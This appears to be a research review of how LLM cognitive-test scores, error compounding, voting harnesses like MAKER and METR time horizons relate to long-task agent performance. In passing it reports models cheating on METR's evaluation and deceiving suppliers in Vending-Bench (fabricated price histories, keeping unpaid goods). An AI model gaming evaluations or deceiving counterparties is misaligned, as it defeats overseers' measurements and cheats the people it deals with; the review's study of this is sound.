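|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 36% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 90% |

A short test would hardly distinguish a model that is 99.9 per cent accurate at each step from one that is 99.99 per cent accurate, yet the second can complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship between accuracy and task length to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete, including the time horizons that evaluators measure.

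The formula does not fit the Apple results well. It predicts that a model that solves five disks 95 per cent of the time should solve eight about 66 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, but its accuracy had collapsed by eight, so its error rate per move must have been higher with the taller tower.

Errors may also depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies agents that work out value-added tax, notes that this can raise or lower the success rate relative to the formula's prediction. Suppose an agent gets each step of a two-step task right in 90 per cent of cases. It completes 81 per cent of cases if the errors are independent, 90 per cent if both errors always occur in the same cases, and 80 per cent if they never do.

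An agent can also succeed despite making mistakes. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9 per cent of the runs in which research agents reached the right answer. A research agent that follows a poor source can find a better one later, whereas the Tower of Hanoi simulator rejects a solution at its first illegal move.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

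Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning traces. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so the fall was not just due to earlier wrong totals carrying over.

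The decline could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history of the same length in which they controlled the share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level in the smaller models, so length caused part of their decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones.

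Very large models without reasoning traces, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still did worse when the history contained errors. The trading agents that continued a record of buying the wrong shares behaved similarly. In both cases the model tends to continue the pattern in its context, whether it is pursuing a rival goal or making arithmetic errors.

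Self-conditioning is harder to show in an agent doing real work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a "stickiness ratio", the probability of an error after a wrong step divided by the probability of an error after a right one. Independent errors at a constant rate would give a ratio of 1. A higher ratio would be consistent with self-conditioning, but it could also mean that difficult steps tend to occur together. Sinha's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the history and kept the next step the same.

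#### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning traces removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong, and the models' new traces did not refer to those answers. The researchers suggest that training with rewards for correct results may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees, or that the model may work out each turn afresh because its earlier traces are no longer in the context.

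Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their previous total helped some at first, but the checks used up the context and introduced new mistakes. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better than checking. This suits a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but an agent that lost its early instructions this way could forget its goal.

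Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Even the largest models they tested managed no more than six words without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent per step.

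A model can add numbers in any order, so a long sum is not strictly a chain of steps. The researchers therefore also had models multiply matrices, where the order matters, and again found that models needed written reasoning to complete more than one or two steps.

### A million moves without an error

A twenty-disk tower needs 1,048,575 moves. By the compounding formula, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning traces and gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

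The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call. No call contains the long history of moves, so the model has no accumulated errors to copy.

The system also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is three votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of *k* with probability:

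P(right answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right with probability p = 0.999 and an answer needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, the wrong answer wins on about one move in a billion. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99.9 per cent, compared with practically zero without voting. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

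This calculation assumes that repeated answers to the same question fail independently. To make that more likely, MAKER discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues had found that about 10 per cent of the model's replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, apparently because its reasoning had become confused. Discarding these replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

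#### What the result leaves open

The run shows that a system can reliably execute an extremely long plan even when its model is unreliable. It did not test whether GPT-4.1-mini can plan a million moves, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task. The harness tracked the position, counted the votes and requested each move, so the model never had to maintain a goal for longer than one move.

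Meyerson and colleagues draw this distinction between "insights" about how to solve a problem and the execution of a solution, and they limit their claim to execution. When asked for a strategy, models most often suggest the one used in the experiment, so the model might have been able to supply it, but the experiment did not test this. In a preliminary study of multiplying large numbers, they had models break down the problem as well as execute the solution, with promising results.

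*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why such systems work and attributes MAKER's success to combining small subtasks with cross-checking. The same design should help with other long tasks, provided someone can divide them into steps that the model usually gets right.

### When voting fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), the most direct follow-up to the Apple study on checker jumping, gave models a strategy that leads to the shortest solution, unlike the Apple study's search procedure, and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move. In checker jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

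Voting lowers accuracy on moves where the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only about 23 per cent of the time. Each call also receives only the current position, so a wrong position passes to every later call with nothing to reveal the mistake.

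Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model look ahead when its votes disagreed. The model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system discards any attempt that contradicts the moves already made. It then takes a vote among the remaining predictions for the current move. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
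|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers but almost always solved the longer one with 16. An average error rate could not have predicted this, because the outcome depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong. The difficult moves differed between models, so a vote among several models might get some of them right. Lookahead used about 7 million tokens for o4-mini's 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

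The models usually chose a legal and useful move but then wrote the new position with one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour, so the mistakes had little to do with planning. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, as the numbers on the disks seem to do in the Tower of Hanoi, but they did not test this. If they are right, the apparent limit on carrying out long plans partly reflects difficulty copying repeated symbols, which is a case of task impurity.

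GPT-5.2 also did better on some of the larger puzzles when it could make several moves in one reply than when it made each in a separate call. If the first move in a stretch was right, the following ones usually were too. A correct history can therefore help a model as much as a faulty one harms it, and clearing the context after every step removes that help along with the errors.

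## Whether the tests measure related abilities

Psychologists group the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tests under inhibitory control because they believe all three draw on one ability in people. If the same is true of models, a model that does badly on one test will probably do badly on the other two, and perhaps on any task that requires overriding a habit. Otherwise, each score measures only how well the model does on that test.

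Psychologists infer a shared ability from correlations between test scores. People who do well on one test of an ability should tend to do well on other tests of it. These correlations should also be stronger than those with tests of other abilities, because someone quick and attentive will do fairly well on almost any test. The nine tests that Miyake and colleagues gave to students met this standard reasonably well. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports that each test correlated between .40 and .71 with the latent variable it was meant to measure. A later analysis of the same data found one factor common to all nine tests and additional factors specific to updating and shifting, but none specific to inhibition.

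### Few models, many relatives

Correlations between test scores are harder to interpret among models than among people. Models from one family share training data and methods, so five Llama models are much weaker evidence than five unrelated people. Models also differ enormously in size, and larger ones do better at most things, so scores on two tests could correlate even if the tests measure otherwise unrelated abilities. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of mixed ages because both increase with age.

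De Langis and colleagues included only six models in their main comparison. The models scored above human norms on most working-memory tests but below them on the flanker test and card sorting. The researchers report that models with greater working-memory capacity did not show better flexibility or inhibition. The comparison with human norms can't establish this, because the models with the best memory could still be the best card sorters even if all six scored below the human norm.

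In a rough check using their published averages for the six models, accuracy at reversing 15 digits correlates with card-sorting accuracy at about .32 with the basic prompt, .74 with added strategy advice, and .32 again when the prompt sets out the advice under headings. With six models, a correlation must reach about .81 to be statistically significant, so none of these does. A value of .32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −.66 to .90.

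Some of the other tests were unlikely to reveal a relationship because the six models' scores varied so little. All six scored near the maximum on operation span and near guessing on incongruent flanker trials. The study also found that models with more parameters had higher average memory spans (r = .82), so even if scores on the tests had correlated, model size could have been the reason. The results from these six models therefore leave open whether the tests measure related abilities.

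### Predicting a family from the others

CogBattery is much better suited to the question because it covers 54 models from 23 families. Hou and colleagues gave each model one score on each of 13 tests, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The researchers kept only the combinations that captured more variation than they would in randomly shuffled scores.

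Two components exceeded the shuffled data. The first accounted for 39 per cent of the variation and rose closely with model size (r = .80 with the logarithm of the parameter count). Its share fell to 27 per cent when the researchers adjusted every score for size, so size explains much but not all of it. The second contrasted the n-back and flanker tests with a word-list memory test and a betting test. It exceeded the shuffled data only modestly and changed considerably depending on which model families were in the sample, so it would be unwise to name it after a psychological ability.

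Hou and colleagues found that, among models, tests designed to measure the same ability correlated no more strongly than tests designed to measure different abilities. They sorted the tests into five groups: working memory, cognitive control (Stroop, flanker and go/no-go), episodic memory, social reasoning, and metacognition, or judging one's own answers. Some pairs reversed the human pattern. Digit span and the n-back, both working-memory tests, correlated at .32 among people but only .08 among models. Digit span and Stroop, which are in different groups, correlated at .06 in a different sample of people and .44 among models.

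The researchers then asked whether the groups helped to predict the scores of a family that the analysis had not seen. For the Gemma family's Stroop score, for example, the procedure works like this:

1. Remove every Gemma model from the data.
2. Average the scores within each remaining family, and find the main dimension running through the 12 tests other than Stroop.
3. Learn from those families how Stroop scores change along that dimension, and use Gemma's position on it to predict Gemma's Stroop score.
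4. Make a second prediction that also uses Gemma's results on the flanker and go/no-go tests, after subtracting what the main dimension already predicts for them.
5. Compare both predictions with the real score, then repeat the process for every family and every test.

If models have a general capacity for cognitive control, a family that does unusually well for its overall level on flanker and go/no-go should also do so on Stroop, and the second prediction should be closer. Across all families and tests, it was about 3 per cent closer, with an uncertainty range from 6 per cent further off to 6 per cent closer.

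Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes as the psychological ones. About 15 per cent of these groupings predicted at least as well as the psychological grouping. Grouping the tests by the kind of answer they required gave no reliable improvement either.

To check whether their method could detect groups, the researchers simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as strong as in one human sample. In 97 of the sets, the real grouping beat at least 95 per cent of the arbitrary ones. The method is therefore unlikely to have missed groups this strong, though it could have missed weaker ones. The uncertainty range around the gain was a much less sensitive test, excluding zero in only 26 of the sets.

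A weakness of the analysis is that its scores are bound to favour a general dimension. For Stroop, each model's score was its average accuracy over congruent and incongruent trials, so it reflected both how well the model understood the task and how well it handled conflict. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures closer to the usual psychological ones, such as the interference effect. They found one dimension, and the groups still did not reliably help.

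### The general factor

If most differences between models lie along one dimension, that dimension should also appear in ordinary AI benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a factor analysis on published scores for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, to estimate how few underlying variables could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

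A common factor in test scores doesn't require a single mechanism inside the models. Developers tend to improve knowledge, coding and reasoning together when they train a larger model on better data, so scores would rise together even if separate mechanisms produced them. A common factor can also hide important differences. For example, Huang and colleagues separated two planning abilities, and only one improved much with model size.

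Haznitrama and colleagues' own battery largely follows the general factor. Across ten models, its combined score correlated at .86 with an average of 11 benchmarks. The researchers nevertheless argue that the individual tests measure distinct abilities. Their best evidence is that scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with the benchmark average (r = .09) but correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning (r = .87). Psychologists look for this pattern when checking whether a test measures a distinct ability, but the second correlation is based on six models.

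The evidence for set-shifting is weaker. Scores on the hard text version of card sorting correlated at only .24 with scores on switching between tasks in a conversation. The researchers suggest that card sorting is more demanding because the model must keep inferring new rules. With ten models, a correlation of .24 could mean that the tests measure two unrelated abilities or that they measure one ability badly.

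They also compared which parts of the battery were difficult for models and for people. On this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. The other eight models showed no such resemblance, and some tended to do relatively well where people struggled. Two models can therefore have similar total scores but have difficulty with different parts of the test.

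### People's scores are also hard to group

The evidence that executive functions are related in people is weaker than the tests' reputation suggests, which makes it harder to conclude that they are related in people but not in models. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that a test can produce a dependable average effect and still be poor at telling individuals apart. Nearly everyone is slower when a colour word conflicts with its ink, so the Stroop effect is easy to reproduce. But if everyone slows down by a similar amount, small measurement errors are enough to change how people rank.

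Reliability in this sense is the share of variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The same measurement error lowers reliability more when people's true effects are more alike. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and nothing changes between sessions. If people's true effects also have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = .5. If their standard deviation is 20 milliseconds, it is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = .8.

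Hedge and colleagues gave students the same tests twice, three weeks apart, in two studies of about 50 people each.

| Measure | Reliability, first study | Reliability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker: time on incongruent trials | .66 | .62 |
| Flanker: extra time on incongruent trials | .40 | .57 |
| Stroop: extra time on incongruent trials | .60 | .66 |
| Go/no-go: wrong presses | .76 | .76 |

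Subtracting one condition from another made the flanker measure less reliable. People differ a great deal in general slowness, and the subtraction removes those differences, so error makes up a larger share of the variation that remains.

Unreliable scores also weaken any correlation between tests. The flanker and Stroop slowdowns correlated at only .14. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of roughly .5 and .6, the corrected correlation is .14 ÷ √(.5 × .6), or about .25. Even after correction, two of the best-known tests of inhibition have little in common. By contrast, wrong presses on go/no-go correlated at .52 with performance on a similar test in which people must stop when they hear a tone.

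Better tests may solve part of the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a flanker test and a combined test that includes Stroop, each of which measures individuals reliably in under 100 trials. But reliability may not be the only problem, because some studies have failed to find a single inhibition factor even after allowing for measurement noise. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) review several such failed attempts, with and without that allowance, in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*. In one, 11 inhibition tests split into two related factors, one for resisting prepotent responses and one for ignoring distractors.

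Löffler and colleagues go further and conclude that the common factor in executive tests is the speed at which people take in information. They estimated this speed from both response times and errors, and compared executive tests with simple tasks that make minimal executive demands. If they are right, the factor that some psychologists attribute to goal maintenance is something more basic, and it affects people's scores across tests much as model size affects the scores of AI models.

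Models can score consistently on a test that doesn't measure the intended ability. In CogBattery, reliability between separate parts or versions of the same test was .87 to 1.00 for every test except the betting one, so poor reliability doesn't explain why the tests didn't form the expected groups. But a model that answers LEFT on every flanker trial is also perfectly consistent, and its score doesn't measure inhibition. The CogBattery figures also come from one prompt per test, and de Langis and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could change accuracy considerably.

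### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can disable a model's internal components and see which abilities suffer, which they can't ethically do with healthy people. If disabling the components used for the Stroop task also impaired flanker and go/no-go performance but little else, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than any correlation.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They made pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and identified the 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons (its small computing units) that mattered most to the difference. They replaced those neurons' activity with that from the other problem in the pair. Across six open models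 with 24 to 123 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5 points on tasks of different kinds.

Models can therefore have components that serve a group of related tasks. The formal-reasoning group is the closest to executive function, because in people its tasks engage a brain network involved in many kinds of demanding work. But the group consisted of arithmetic, logic and computer code. Han and colleagues didn't test Stroop interference, switching or updating, so their result doesn't show that executive tests rely on shared components.

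Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of a model's internal activity that was enough for judging whether a short argument is valid. Partway through Qwen3-8B, the activity for each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and two directions in that space were enough. In Gemma-4-12B, one direction was enough. Removing only those directions reduced accuracy on logic from about 99 per cent to 51 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It had almost no effect on performance in a variant of the Stroop test, word recall, factual knowledge or multiplication.

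This result separates logic from cognitive control and working memory in two fairly small models. It does not show whether Stroop and word recall depend on the same mechanism, because removing a logic component would leave both intact either way. To find out, researchers would have to find and remove the directions needed for Stroop, then test the flanker task and word recall.

They would also need to vary the answer format. In the late layers of Qwen3-8B, the directions that Kean and Boix-Adsera had found for logic controlled the choice between writing "1" and "2". Removing them ruined the model's accuracy on factual questions with those answer labels, but not on the same questions with "A" and "B". Two executive tests could easily appear to share a mechanism just because they use the same answer labels.

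### What "weak inhibitory control" can mean

Calling a model weak at inhibition is defensible as a description of its result on one test. It can mean that conflicting information lowered the model's accuracy more than it lowered people's, in a particular version of the test with a particular prompt. But it doesn't justify predicting how the model will do on another test. On average, the nine largest models in CogBattery showed more flanker interference than people did, yet they never pressed when they shouldn't have on go/no-go. An evaluator who gave only one of these tests could call the same models weak or excellent at inhibition, depending on the test.

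The label also doesn't establish why a model failed. In an earlier version of their study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), de Langis and colleagues suggest that models may do badly on the flanker test because they have trouble with the idea of the centre. A model that can't find the middle letter needs a different remedy from one that finds it but responds to the letters around it.

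Labels for card sorting have the same weakness. In that earlier version, perseverative errors made up 31 to 50 per cent of the six models' answers, which looks like severe rigidity. In the published version, which used different prompts, they made up no more than 10 per cent of the same models' answers. Calling the models "perseverative" would have treated a result that depended heavily on the test setup as a trait of the models.

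To support a broader claim about inhibitory control, researchers would need several conflict tests with different materials and answer formats, each with a matched version without conflict. Models of similar size would have to rank in roughly the same order on each test, and disabling the components a model uses for one test would have to impair its performance on the others. Until someone finds that pattern, it is more accurate to report that a model gave the word instead of the colour on a certain share of incongruent trials than to say that it lacks self-control.

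## Whether the scores predict performance on long tasks

A low score on a short test matters to someone choosing an agent only if it predicts trouble on real work. Burnell and colleagues expect on theoretical grounds that it does. For instance, they think a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks. But they say "empirical work is still needed" to show how each faculty relates to practical performance.

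Psychologists have asked the same question about people for decades, and their results are not encouraging.

### Tests and everyday life in people

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013) reviewed 20 studies that compared executive-function tests with ratings of everyday behaviour, in which people or those who know them answer questions about problems like losing track of a task. Only 68 of the 286 correlations were statistically significant. The median correlation was .19, and squaring it shows that a test score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

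Unreliable measurement partly explains why the correlation is weak. If the tests had a reliability of .6 and the ratings .8, the standard correction would raise the correlation to about .27, which is still low. Toplak and colleagues conclude that the tests measure how efficiently people process information when an examiner has set the task, while the ratings measure how well people pursue goals under ordinary conditions.

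Shallice and Burgess (1991) described three patients with frontal-lobe injuries who did well on most standard tests but could not organise their daily lives. They sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a few items, finding out some facts and being in a certain place at a certain time. The patients also had to follow rules, such as entering a shop only to buy something. They worked less efficiently than healthy people and broke more rules.

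In a companion test called Six Elements, people have 15 minutes for three kinds of simple task, each in two parts. They have to attempt all six parts but don't have time to finish them, so they must decide for themselves when to leave one and start another. The patients had trouble with this test too.

None of the errands was hard on its own, but nobody told the patient what to do next. In a card-sorting test, the examiner presents each card and waits for an answer. Most tests of language models work the same way, with each question given in the prompt. An agent version of Six Elements would set several small jobs, allow too few steps to finish them all, and give no reminders. The evaluator could then count the jobs the agent neglected separately from those it attempted and got wrong.

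### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

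METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. METR then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve to its results:

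P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the function Huang and colleagues used in their model of planning abilities, so a task as long as the horizon has a predicted success rate of 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the predicted success rate is 80 per cent.

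GPT-5, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). From these two points, β is about 0.81, and the curve predicts a 26 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks.

If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, as the compounding formula assumes, an agent with GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon would have an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes and would complete 9 per cent of eight-hour tasks. GPT-5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than the formula predicts, so something besides task length must affect its chance of success.

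METR's breakdown of the results supports the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3 per cent of tasks.

Most of these failures were therefore systematic rather than random. GPT-5 may have lacked a skill that some tasks required, or it may have made the same control error every time, as models did on certain moves in checker jumping. Pass/fail results are not enough to tell which.

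#### The 2026 figures and their uncertainty

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the leading agents. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June, METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

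In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is a rough figure. On the earlier set of tasks, none longer than 30 hours, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often made the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, so the trend is much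 more certain than any single model's horizon.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. An agent can therefore increase its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

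### Comparing the two kinds of score

GPT-5 was one of the models that improved only slightly on the long Stroop lists in September 2025. It also did much worse than people on the hard picture version of the spatial search that Haznitrama and colleagues used. Yet in August 2025, METR found that it could complete about half of software tasks lasting a little over two hours. A poor score on either test therefore did not rule out success on tasks of that length.

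The tested abilities may still matter for long tasks. Both poor scores came from tests that used pictures, while most of METR's tasks involve software, and GPT-5 did almost perfectly on the spatial search once the researchers added text. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and definite success criteria, so an agent seldom has to work out what the user wants. GPT-5 still failed about half of the two-hour tasks, and weak control could have caused some of those failures.

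A model can also score well on a test and still fall short on real work. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The leading models fall short on work that relies on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in METR's November update in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. An ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't state its goal, but the player finds out on winning a level. A model designing an evaluation gets no such signal and has to judge what would make the evaluation worth running.

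#### Results from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use agents, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives some of the results. Agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

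Checking a training run seems closer to the psychological tests than working on inference code does, because the agent has to notice a problem among many normal readings. A general weakness in executive control would probably affect this work too. The agents' trouble with inference code more likely comes from the engineering, though the two kinds of task may also differ in length.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks that agents can handle at work. For matched models, the 80 per cent horizon estimated from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon would be about 12 minutes by Naam's numbers.

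The size of this gap is doubtful. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. An 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of a company's real tasks were impossible, no agent could reach an 80 per cent success rate at any length.

If both of OpenAI's figures are roughly right, though, the success rate falls only from 80 per cent to 46 per cent as tasks lengthen from 12 minutes to around three hours. This decline is even more gradual than GPT-5's on METR's tasks. If so, much of the failure on workplace tasks must come from what the tasks involve rather than how long they take, and a test that measured only how long an agent could keep going would miss it.

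### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench resembles the errands test more closely than METR's tasks do. In the original version, by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices, refill the machine and pay a small daily fee. Each job is simple, but the agent has to keep doing them all for months of simulated time and decide which to do next.

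Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average in Vending-Bench than the one person who tried it, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got into what Backlund and Petersson call "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. After failing to stock the vending machine, it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

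Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and the point at which the context fills up and the harness has to cut old messages. The agents could also have kept important facts in their notes or searchable database after the original messages were gone. Sonnet's breakdown began with a false assumption about a delivery, and its later actions followed from it. This looks more like a failure to revise an assumption than a failure to store information, but the benchmark has no comparison condition that could confirm it.

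#### Vending-Bench 2

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists additions including dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end. These scores are averages of five or six runs from September 2026, taken from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

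| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance. The estimate comes from calculating what is possible, not from testing people.

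Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than the older Opus 5, but the margin of error on Opus 5's average is $2,094, so this gap isn't good evidence that the newer model is worse at staying organised.

Deception can also raise the balance, so an agent that cheats well could make more money than one that plans better but deals honestly. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Anyone comparing these balances with scores on a planning or inhibition test would need to separate the profits of good management from those of deception.

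### Studies that test the prediction directly

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè and colleagues (2025) compared the same models' scores on cognitive tests, ordinary benchmarks and interactive games. The study covers 11 tasks and nine models and uses rank correlations, according to a survey by Hou and colleagues. Scores on tests of causal and logical reasoning correlated with results on both benchmarks and games, while scores on tests of executive functions and social skills correlated more with results on games.

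The games included Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. This makes the result somewhat plausible, because the player has to suppress the words that come most easily and follow the rule for several turns.

However, with nine models a rank correlation must reach about .70 to be statistically significant, and model size could again explain the relationship. The games are also very short compared with an agent's work. The correlation of .86 that Haznitrama and colleagues found between their battery and standard benchmarks has the same limitations. With ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .50 to .97, and the correlation does not concern long tasks.

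In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales for demands such as attention, metacognition or a certain kind of knowledge. They measure how each model's success changes as each demand rises, and use this to predict whether that model will answer a new question correctly. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, this predicted success better than methods that used only the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

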